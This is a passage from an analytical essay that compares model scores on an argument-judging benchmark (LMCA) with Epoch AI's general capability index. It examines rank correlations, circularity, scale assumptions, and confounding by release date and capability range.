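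Studies with other data also find a dominant first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first factor explained almost 70% of the variance in its dataset. Later papers give different figures for Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study of 591 models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the first factor's share at 85%, while Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts it at about 66%.

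As a more demanding test, Ho and colleagues checked whether their single-number capability estimates predict METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a human would need. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the others. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test explained a median of 62%.

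Based on these results, if LMCA behaves like an ordinary benchmark, its rank correlation with any other benchmark should be about 0.7, and its correlation with an index of many benchmarks should be higher. A correlation of 0.7 would therefore not suggest that skill at judging arguments tracks general capability unusually closely.

### What one number leaves out

A model's score on a single benchmark can be far from what its ECI suggests. In an older table from Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an ECI of 146 and solves 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers, while GPT-5 mini on its medium setting has a lower ECI of 142 but solves 19%.

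Some of these departures follow a pattern. Epoch AI's second component has positive weights on benchmarks where models carry out tasks on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights on video questions (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath tier (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant when compared with components from random data of the same shape.

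Ho and colleagues looked for specialisation by comparing predicted and actual scores, and found a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. This is probably because the companies concentrate on different skills. If one of them also worked harder on philosophical argument than the others, its models would do better on LMCA than expected from their ECI.

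Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI calculates the first two by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the main fit and re-estimating only the models' capabilities, using scores from the relevant domain. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The method requires at least two benchmarks per domain, so LMCA alone could not support a version for judging arguments.

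Studies differ in how many dimensions they find. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on shared benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* found up to three factors larger than chance would produce. Burnell and colleagues, in a 2023 study of 29 models on 27 tasks, also found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single factor, although it did not explain all the correlations between benchmarks. MMLU and GSM8K, for example, remained correlated, probably because both contain science or mathematics questions.

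A four-axis version of the ECI gives each model four abilities and each benchmark a weight on each ability. The axes roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. This version predicts left-out scores much better than a single axis does. However, only about 6% of the cells in its table have scores, and repeated fits produced different axes until its makers added assumptions, such as that a new model usually improves on its predecessor. Part of the need for extra axes also comes from including human test-takers in the data, because they find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern.

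Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in an open leaderboard's results is mostly a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that separately accounted for size fitted the scores better and no longer had the dominant factor. It also predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than a method based on principal components. If Kearns is right, a correlation between LMCA and such a factor could mean only that larger models score higher on both.

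Krakauer claims that the single dimension accounts for less of the variation among newer models. On four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards.

The last figure is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. With so few, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average even if the models' scores on four benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm the change. When he adds models one at a time and keeps the earlier ones, the first component's share stays above 90% and ends at 93%.

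Another of Krakauer's findings, that the general factor hides specialisation, is partly a product of the arithmetic. After he removes the first component from five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations average −0.24, and seven of them are negative. But his first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the models are like. The remaining positive correlations are more informative, though they are based on only 19 models. Scores in competition mathematics still correlate with those in graduate-level science (0.59), and scores in school arithmetic with those in writing code (0.53).

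These analyses don't establish whether judging arguments is a separate dimension. An analysis can find a dimension only if some of its benchmarks measure it, and the benchmarks in these tables mainly cover mathematics, programming, knowledge questions and practical computer tasks.

### LMCA is now part of the ECI

A benchmark correlates with any index that contains it, partly because its own scores help determine the index. Epoch AI's rank correlations between the ECI and its component benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. That median is well above the 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Most of the gap probably comes from averaging rather than from the benchmarks' own influence on the index. Combining many benchmarks averages out the noise in each, which makes the index a better measure than any one benchmark.

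A simplified case shows how much circularity can add. Suppose the index is a plain average of equally spread scores, and that all benchmarks other than the judgement test have a correlation of 0.73 with one another. The table shows the judgement test's correlation with the average of the other benchmarks, and then with an average that also includes the judgement test:

| Judgement test's correlation with each other benchmark | Benchmarks, counting the judgement test | Correlation with index if left out | Correlation with index if included |
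|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 15 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.73 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 0.30 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Circularity matters little for an ordinary benchmark in a large index, but a great deal when the judgement test measures something rather different from the other benchmarks and each model has only a few scores. In the last row, it makes a weak relationship look almost twice as strong as it is.

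Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks used to calculate ECI values for 264 models. The list includes LMCA and DTBench but not ACCoRD. The two shared benchmarks make up 80% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index by weight, so comparing that index with the ECI is more circular than comparing LMCA with a typical benchmark on the list. A model needs only four usable scores to get an ECI value, so LMCA and DTBench could make up half of the scores behind a model's value.

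LMCA's effect on the ECI depends on its fitted slope and noise level. A noisy benchmark with a shallow slope would have little effect on the ECI of models with many other scores. Even a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, but the curve runs to 100. Unless LMCA's scores are rescaled, the fit could underestimate the capability of judges near that ceiling.

The cleanest solution is to refit the ECI without LMCA, and also without DTBench if the comparison is with the Conceptual Reasoning Index. This is feasible because the code is public, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Older editions of the ECI should also be safe, because Epoch AI takes its LMCA scores from the public leaderboard of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues announced only on 12 August 2026.

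Someone who doesn't want to refit the index could compare LMCA with the mathematics or software engineering version of the ECI. A model's value in either version comes only from its scores in that domain, so LMCA affects it only slightly, through the fixed difficulties and slopes. But mathematics and software engineering are each much narrower than general capability.

### Equal distances on the scale

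According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point rise in the ECI should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. This would make the ECI an interval scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius, on which equal differences mean equal amounts. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the ECI is not an interval scale, because the distances between scores come from the choice of curve.

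The logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. On ARC-AGI, each of these steps equals about 4.8 ECI points. It is hard to see how anyone could show that the steps are equal. According to the essay, other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well, and they would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of any shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

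People also design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. A steady rise in the ECI may therefore partly reflect how new benchmarks are made, as well as how fast models improve.

The spacing of ECI values makes no difference to rank correlations, which depend only on order. It should not matter much for ordinary correlations either, because the essay finds a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI values and the models' ranks. But the spacing does matter for claims that models gain a certain number of LMCA points for every ECI point, or that judgement has begun to fall behind capability at the top of the scale. LMCA scores have the same problem, since going from 30 to 40 may not be as large an improvement as going from 60 to 70.

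Small differences in ECI also don't reliably show which model is more capable. In the older Epoch AI table, GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.0 on its medium setting and 149.6 on its high setting, even though the high setting scored better on both benchmarks listed for it, a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier (91% against 87%) and FrontierMath (27% against 25%). If two models with ECIs this close swap places in an LMCA ranking, that is almost no evidence about how judgement relates to capability.

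## How closely judgement scores have followed capability so far

The first evidence on the link comes from the 2025 LMCA paper, in which Cooper and colleagues ranked 42 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025). They found that newer and higher-tier models were usually better judges. They compared their ranking with other leaderboards by eye, without computing a correlation. Epoch AI has ECI values for most of the same models, and the rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.85.

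### The 2025 ranking

Cooper and colleagues gave each model the basic prompt, which contains no rated examples, and compared the model's overall ratings with Emery Cooper's on 856 pairs of critiques from 255 positions. GPT-5 had the lowest weighted pairwise ranking error (0.080), followed by o3-pro (0.083) and Claude Opus 4.1 (0.090). Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.171), GPT-4.1 nano (0.173) and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (0.174) did about as well as random ratings, which had an error of 0.173.

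The paper's claim about generations and tiers holds up well. Among the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, the newer model had the lower error in 14 of the 15 cases where one model succeeds another of the same tier, as GPT-5 mini succeeds GPT-4.1 mini. The higher tier also had the lower error in 12 of the 13 comparisons between neighbouring tiers of one generation. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4, which had an error of 0.098 against 0.099 for Claude Opus 4. On the paper's other measure, the custom weighted loss, Opus 4 did much better (0.242 against 0.279).

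Many of these differences are too small to mean much individually. GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.127 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.128, while the 95% interval for a single model is about ±0.02. GPT-5's interval (0.064 to 0.096) overlaps with the interval for o4-mini, which came ninth (0.084 to 0.124). The intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty about the order, because all the models rated the same critiques, and an unusually hard set would raise all their errors together. Still, the 26 comparisons out of 28 that went the expected way are much better evidence together than any one of them is alone.

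Cooper and colleagues also looked at three other leaderboards. SimpleBench is a set of questions on which ordinary people did better than the leading models when it was released. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard combines several benchmarks. LMArena, which they regard as popular but arguably less meaningful, has people vote for the better of two models' answers. They say their ranking agrees with these, which could mean a correlation of 0.6 or of 0.95.

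If sycophancy or safety training harms the judgement of stronger models, the effect was too weak to reverse the models' ranking. It could still have made the stronger models worse judges than they would otherwise have been.

### Two newer models that did worse

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the only model with a higher error than its predecessor. Its ranking error was 0.111 ± 0.019, compared with 0.103 ± 0.017 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its custom weighted loss was also higher (0.301 ± 0.013 against 0.290 ± 0.013). The intervals overlap on both measures, so the two models may well be equally good judges.

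Even equal scores would be surprising, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is clearly more capable in general than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI gives them ECIs of 141.8 and 134.3, with 90% intervals that don't overlap. When OpenAI's models improved by a similar amount, from GPT-4o (129.1) to GPT-4.1 (137.5), the ranking error fell from 0.146 to 0.127. The ECI of Claude 3.7 Sonnet presumably reflects its results with thinking, but Cooper and colleagues got an error of 0.111 for it with thinking too.

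Gemini 2.5 Flash is a different kind of exception, because the two measures disagree about it:

| Model | Custom weighted loss | Weighted pairwise ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.375 ± 0.016 | 0.118 ± 0.018 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 ± 0.013 | 0.143 ± 0.022 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.358 ± 0.015 | 0.174 ± 0.025 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has a worse custom loss than its predecessor, by much more than the margin of error. Its ranking error is better, though the intervals overlap. The most likely explanation is that it orders critiques better but uses the scale differently from the experts, for instance by rating most critiques too highly. The third row supports this. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ranks critiques no better than chance, yet it has a lower custom loss than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the custom loss here must reflect something other than how well a model tells good critiques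 from bad ones.

By the custom loss alone, Google's newer model appears to be a worse judge than the older one. The ranking error is therefore the safer guide to whether judgement follows capability.

### A rank correlation with the ECI

The following nine models appear both in the LMCA ranking and in Epoch AI's table of ECI values, which uses data from 1 September 2026. They cover almost the whole range from weak to strong:

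| Model | ECI | ECI rank | Ranking error | LMCA rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 1 | 0.080 | 1 | 0 |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | 2 | 0.083 | 2 | 0 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 3 | 0.094 | 3 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 146.4 | 4 | 0.104 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145.8 | 5 | 0.115 | 6 | 1 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 6 | 0.122 | 7 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 7 | 0.103 | 4 | 9 |
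| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | 8 | 0.146 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 9 | 0.148 | 9 | 0 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 12, so Spearman's rho is 1 − (6 × 12)/(9 × 80), or 0.90. This figure comes from comparing Cooper and colleagues' table with Epoch AI's, and neither group published it.

Rho is below 1 only because of Claude 3.5 Sonnet; the other eight models are in the same order on both lists. On the custom weighted loss, the same nine models give a rho of 0.93, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet again has the largest gap between its two ranks. With only nine models, the figure is imprecise, and a rough 95% interval is 0.6 to 0.98.

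The two sources don't always describe the same version of a model. The LMCA table lists Gemini 2.5 Pro without a date, while Epoch AI lists three 2025 versions, with values from 143.0 to 145.8. The table above uses the last of them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would be in fifth place with any of the three. Settings also differ, since the LMCA ranking mostly used models' default settings rather than their best ones. LMCA scores may also have slightly influenced some of these ECI values, which date from after the launch of the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

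A pattern among nine chosen models could be due to chance, so it is better to use every model that can be matched. Epoch AI has an entry for 33 of the 42 models. The match for one of them, a GPT-4 version from January 2024, is a little uncertain because Epoch AI's label and release date are inconsistent. Across these 33 models, rho is 0.85, with a rough 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.92. On the custom weighted loss, rho is 0.83 across the 27 models that have a match.

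Models with a higher ECI generally had lower ranking errors. Of the 14 models with an ECI above 140, all but GPT-5 nano had an error of 0.131 or less. Of the 17 with an ECI below 136, all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.143 or more.

LMCA's rank correlation with the ECI is 0.85, slightly below Epoch AI's figure of 0.90 for the typical benchmark that goes into the ECI. Epoch AI's figure comes from other sets of models, so the small gap may mean nothing. The 0.85 correlation is high enough to rule out the idea that general benchmarks hardly predicted how well models judged arguments, at least for models up to August 2025.

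Some of the remaining disagreement is noise. The 95% intervals imply a standard error of about 0.01 for each model's ranking error, and the 33 errors have a standard deviation of 0.028, so noise accounts for at most about 14% of their variance. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the share of variance that isn't noise, which raises it from 0.85 to about 0.91. This is a rough estimate because the correction is designed for ordinary correlations, but it suggests that the LMCA and ECI orders would not agree perfectly even if LMCA had many more critiques.

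### Which models are out of place

Agreement is higher among models from the same company, which is how Cooper and colleagues put their claim in the first place:

| Models | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 0.87 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 0.93 |
| Google | 6 | 1.00 |
| All, including Microsoft and Mistral | 33 | 0.85 |

The six Google models rank in the same order on judgement as on general capability, although six models are too few for this to be strong evidence. The correlation for all 33 models is lower because companies differ in how well their models judge arguments at a given level of general capability.

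The clearest case is Anthropic, whose eight Claude models all rank better on LMCA than on the ECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the largest gap, at about twelve places, and Claude 3 Opus ranks between nine and ten places better. Of the nine Claude models with both an ECI and a custom weighted loss, eight rank better on the loss and one ranks the same on both. Anthropic may have trained its models in a way that helps with this kind of reasoning. The ECI may also slightly underrate them, or LMCA may happen to suit them, for example because of which model judges helped select its critiques. The rankings alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

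The six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, all rank lower on LMCA than on the ECI. The gap is nine places for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and between one and five for the others. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would inflate those models' ECI scores. Cooper and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Phi-4 in compressed versions, which may explain those models' lower LMCA ranks, since compression can make a model slightly worse.

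The gap between LMCA rank and ECI rank also varies among OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 rank about eight places higher on LMCA than on the ECI, while GPT-4.1 nano ranks nine places lower and GPT-5 nano between eleven and twelve places lower. GPT-4.1 nano has a slightly higher ECI than GPT-4o (130.9 against 129.1), but it ranks critiques no better than chance, while GPT-4o does better (0.173 ± 0.023 against 0.146 ± 0.024).

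Small, recent models seem to have caught up with older and larger ones faster on general benchmarks than on judging arguments. That would fit the idea that much recent training improves mathematics and code in particular. The pattern is tentative, though, because it was not predicted in advance and GPT-5 nano's custom weighted loss is almost exactly what would be expected from its ECI. Not all small models do badly, either. A July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters had a ranking error of 0.142, slightly better than GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, though Epoch AI's table has no ECI value for it.

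### The record since 2025

The newer evidence comes mainly from the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, a trend Cooper and colleagues base on each company's most generally capable model at the time of release. As of 10 August 2026, the trend showed no signs of flattening, and the top score (73.6 ± 2.1, from Claude Opus 5) was still well short of the ceiling.

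The steady rise shows that companies' best models have kept improving at whatever the index measures. It is weaker evidence of a link with general capability than the 2025 ranking, because the trend includes few models from any one date and no weak models from recent years. Index scores and general capability could therefore both have risen over time without being linked.

Some exceptions on the index also seem at first to count against a close link. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash are their companies' best models on many outside benchmarks, but each scores lower on the index than another model from the same company. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores lower than Opus 5.

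On the ECI, however, the gaps within these companies are small. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a score of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and Opus 5 a score of 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7), so either could be the more capable. Muse Spark 1.2 scores 155.2, less than a point above Muse Spark 1.1. Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 154.1, slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.6) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (154.4), so the index and the ECI may not conflict on Google's models.

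We can learn almost nothing from these near-ties about how judgement follows capability. A real exception would be a model that is five or ten ECI points ahead of the models it is compared with and still judges arguments worse. None of the three is close to that.

A few results on LMCA's older scale also extend the 2025 ranking. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a weighted pairwise ranking error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, and 0.100 for the open model Qwen 3.6-27B. Opus 4.8 has an ECI of 157.7, about 8 points above GPT-5, the best judge in the 2025 ranking.

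These figures are close to what the earlier relationship would predict. Between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 23.5 points and the ranking error fell by 0.068, a drop of about 0.003 per point. Extending that trend over the 7.7 points between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 gives an expected error of about 0.058. The Qwen model has no ECI value, but a close relative, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, has an ECI of 145.0. That is close to the 144.4 of Claude Opus 4.1, which had an error of 0.090.

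The match should not be taken too literally because the newer evaluation was small, used a different selection of critiques, and averaged three responses per critique, which lowers the error. Opus 4.8, the much more capable model, was also much the better judge when each model had to give its rating without reasoning first, with an error of 0.065 compared with 0.108 for Qwen.

Google and xAI released newer models within days of the August scores. Gemini 3.7 Flash has an ECI of 157.1, which is 2.5 points above any earlier Google model in Epoch AI's table. Its score on the index would therefore be a somewhat better test than Gemini 3.6 Flash's of whether the index and the ECI agree about Google's best model.

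LMCA scores can keep tracking the ECI only until the best models approach the maximum score. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate from past scores that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027. A weaker correlation among the best models in 2027 would therefore not be enough to show that judgement has stopped improving with capability.

### Other tests of judging arguments

Size and general capability are less reliable guides to how well models judge arguments in other researchers' tests, which used quite different material. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open-weight models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Olmo 2 and Command-R), with between 7 and 104 billion parameters. They used a dataset of 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics, from which crowdworkers had already compared 13,952 pairs.

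For each pair of arguments, the model chose the better one on one of three dimensions, or said they were equal. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Rhetorical quality is how persuasive the argument would be to its audience, including its emotional appeal. Dialectical quality is how much the argument helps resolve the disagreement, for instance by answering counterarguments. Each model judged every pair three times, and the majority answer counted.

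Agreement with the crowdworkers is given as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges would agree on 40% of pairs by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 70%, halfway from 40% to 100%. The best model, Llama-70B, reached a kappa of 0.493.

Ocampo and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the comparisons into a ranking. The model gives each argument a strength γ, and argument i beats argument j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). An argument with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. The strengths derived from Llama-70B's choices had correlations of 0.327 to 0.477 with those from the crowdworkers' choices, depending on the type of correlation.

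Ocampo and colleagues describe the smaller models in this study as less accurate, though more consistent when asked the same question again. But the best model was not the largest, and some models of different sizes and families agreed with the crowdworkers about equally well while disagreeing with one another. All 12 models were also much less capable than today's best. Epoch AI's values for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models range from 122.6 to 127.4, about the level of Claude 3 Opus. The study therefore can't show whether today's best models would do better.

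The low correlations don't mean that these models are poor judges, because only one crowdworker compared each pair. Nobody knows how often a second crowdworker would have agreed, so there is no estimate of the best possible score.

A test using debate speeches has firmer human ratings. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, averaging about 600 words, from a dataset IBM had built to evaluate its automatic debating system. For each speech, 15 crowdworkers had rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Sternlicht and colleagues asked 23 models to do the same.

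Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse than larger ones, with a marked jump in performance at about that size. The gap also appears in the average scores models gave to each of the dataset's eight sources of speeches, which include expert human debaters and the older language model GPT-2. For the four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, these averages had correlations of 0.70 to 0.91 with the averages from human judges. For the three smaller Qwen2.5 models, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.13.

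Above that threshold, the link between capability and judgement becomes erratic. On a version of kappa that compares a model with individual crowdworkers, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models did better than GPT-4o, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the average crowdworker. On rank correlation with the average human rating, larger models did better overall, but OpenAI's o3 did poorly, even though it has the highest ECI of the models tested and came fourth of 42 on LMCA.

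This is partly because kappa depends on how a model uses the scale. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B but was worse at ranking the speeches. Strong models generally gave lower ratings than people did, especially to machine-made speeches. The largest Qwen model gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, much as the crowdworkers did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the crowdworkers' average. A model that puts most weak speeches at the bottom of a five-point scale may also rank them less accurately, which could be part of o3's problem on the second measure.

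The more basic difference from LMCA is what the human ratings measure. LMCA raters judge how much of a position a critique refutes, so a generally capable model that detects a subtle error should get closer to their ratings. Crowdworkers may like a speech for its delivery or structure and overlook the same error, so a more capable model could move further from their ratings by judging the arguments better. This might have happened with GPT-2's speeches, which can read smoothly even when their arguments are weak, but without expert ratings of the same speeches we can't tell whether the models or the crowdworkers were more accurate.

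Cooper and colleagues also have reservations about the older argument datasets because most of the arguments are only a sentence or two long and relatively shallow. Scores on such a test may stop rising with capability quite early. Ocampo and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 was worse at ranking arguments than smaller systems trained specifically for the task, so even when scores do reflect skill, that skill need not come from general capability.

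## Confounds from the choice of models and from time

The rank correlation of 0.85 between LMCA and the ECI comes from models released from November 2023 to August 2025. Both scores rose a good deal in that time, so they would have correlated to some extent even if judging arguments had nothing to do with general capability. Choosing models with a narrower range of capability or from a different mix of companies could also have produced a quite different figure.

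### Two rising scores correlate on their own

Suppose a model's general score and its judgement score each depend only on its release date and luck, with the luck independent for each score. The correlation between the two scores is then the product of their correlations with release date. If those are 0.95 and 0.90, the scores have a correlation of 0.855 even though no shared ability affects them.

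The size of this effect depends on the period the releases cover. Suppose one score rises by 14 points a year and another by 10, with models scattered around each trend by a standard deviation of 3 points. The two scores have a correlation of 0.83 if the releases are spread evenly over two years, but only 0.13 if they cover four months. The second score could be anything that grows steadily, such as the number of pages in a model's documentation.

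The real ECI record and the Conceptual Reasoning Index have both risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so their trend lines would have a correlation close to 1. That correlation would be very little evidence that the two indices measure related abilities.

Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations between benchmarks. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 covers both kinds of benchmark. Epoch AI adds in its newsletter that a wide range of release dates helps explain some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models differ, such as METR's time horizons and FrontierMath.

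### Holding the release date constant

A partial correlation removes the part of each score that release date predicts and correlates what remains. If r is the correlation between the two scores, and a and b are their correlations with date, it is

partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With r = 0.90, a = 0.95 and b = 0.90, the numerator is 0.90 − 0.855 = 0.045 and the denominator is √(0.0975 × 0.19) ≈ 0.136, so the partial correlation is about 0.33. Models that were more capable than usual for their date would be only slightly better judges than usual. If both correlations with date were 0.95, the partial correlation would be just below zero.

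Across the 33 models in the LMCA comparison, the correlation between LMCA and the ECI is 0.85. A model's rank by release date, taken from Epoch AI's table, has a correlation of 0.76 with its ECI rank and 0.51 with its LMCA rank. If release date were the only link between LMCA and the ECI, their correlation would be about 0.39, less than half of what is observed. The partial correlation after controlling for release date is 0.82, with a rough 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.91.

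The adjustment changes so little because many of the 33 models are small ones from 2025, which are recent but not especially capable. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano came out on the same day, so release date can't explain the difference between their ECIs (150.0 and 141.1) or between their ranking errors on LMCA (0.080 and 0.152).

Time also accounts for only part of the agreement among ordinary benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks of a public leaderboard in July 2026. A configuration is a model at one reasoning-effort setting, so some models appear several times. Release date explained half of the variance in the general factor. After Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicted, the general factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

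Zhu modelled this adjustment on Kearns's earlier one for model size, which lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu adjusts for release date instead.

Holding date constant can also remove too much. As Zhu points out, later models have newer data, algorithms and training methods, so the part of a score that varies with date includes real progress. If better training in 2025 made models both more capable and better at judging arguments, a partial correlation would discard that link. A low partial correlation would therefore not show that the abilities are unrelated, but a high one, like the 0.82 here, is more informative because something other than date must connect the two scores.

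### Why the nine-model example can't be adjusted

The smaller comparison of nine models, with its rank correlation of 0.90, cannot be corrected in this way because the order of the models by release date is nearly the same as their order by capability, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When models with and without thinking are counted separately, six of the nine had the highest ECI of any model when they came out, and two more are later versions of models that set such a record. The ninth, o4-mini, never held the record in any version.

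When two variables are that similar, the data contain very little information about which one is associated with judgement. The partial correlation for the nine models is 0.67, but the rough 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.93. The estimate also depends on which version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is in the LMCA table, which doesn't date it. The calculation assumes the June 2025 version, and with the March version the partial correlation falls to 0.40.

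In a sample made up only of record-setters, the order by release date would be identical to the order by capability, because each new record-holder is by definition both newer and more capable than the last. The formula would then divide by zero. Such samples are easy to collect because models have set new records in quick succession in recent years. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

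### Models released at about the same time

A more direct way to deal with time is to compare only models that came out close together. Enough of the 33 models date from the spring and summer of 2025 to make this possible:

| Released | Models | Developers | Range of ECI | Rank correlation with LMCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 April 2025 | 5 | 1 | 130.9 to 147.1 | 1.00 |
| 5–7 August 2025 | 6 | 2 | 136.8 to 150.0 | 0.89 |
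| 14 April–7 August 2025 | 18 | 4 | 130.9 to 150.0 | 0.86 |

The last row is the most useful because its 18 models differ by up to 19 ECI points, while the ECI record, at 14 points a year, should rise by only about 4.4 points between mid-April and early August. A shared rise over time therefore can't explain much of the range, yet the rank correlation is as high as it was for the full set of models (the rough 95% interval is 0.65 to 0.94). Fifteen of these models also have scores on the custom weighted loss, and the rank correlation there is again 0.86.

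Each of the two shorter windows covers only a few models, but time plays almost no role in them. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, o3 and o4-mini within three days, and LMCA puts the five in the same order as the ECI. A match like that would happen by chance once in 120 times. A rank correlation of 0.89 or more among the six August models would happen by chance once in 60 times.

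Among models released up to August 2025, those released in the same week differ in how well they judge arguments, and the generally more capable ones are usually the better judges. The rise of both scores over time therefore explains little or none of the link between them.

### The range of capability

The 18 models from 2025 range from GPT-4.1 nano, which ranks critiques no better than chance, to the best judge in the study. A correlation is usually higher when the models differ this much. The rank correlation is 0.86 across all 18 models, but only 0.45 among the nine with the highest ECI and 0.38 among the nine with the lowest.

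This is mostly what one would expect from arithmetic. If a correlation is r over a wide range, and a narrower group has k times the spread in capability, the correlation in the narrower group should be about

rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

provided that the underlying relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it is the same everywhere. The ECIs of the top nine have about 0.44 times the spread of all 18, so a correlation of 0.86 should shrink to about 0.59. The observed 0.45 is somewhat lower, but with nine models the rough interval is −0.31 to 0.86.

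The two figures apply to different questions, so neither is the true correlation. The difference between GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 clearly carries over to judging arguments. The best models of a single season span a narrower range, and the ECI was only a weak guide for choosing a judge among them. For example, all three Claude models in the top nine were better judges than o4-mini, which had a higher ECI than any of them.

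Studies that include only flagships, each company's best model at the time, reduce the range in another way. At any one date the flagships are close together in capability, so nearly all the variation in the sample comes from differences between dates. Cooper and colleagues' trend chart for the Conceptual Reasoning Index plots only flagships, so it can't separate capability from time.

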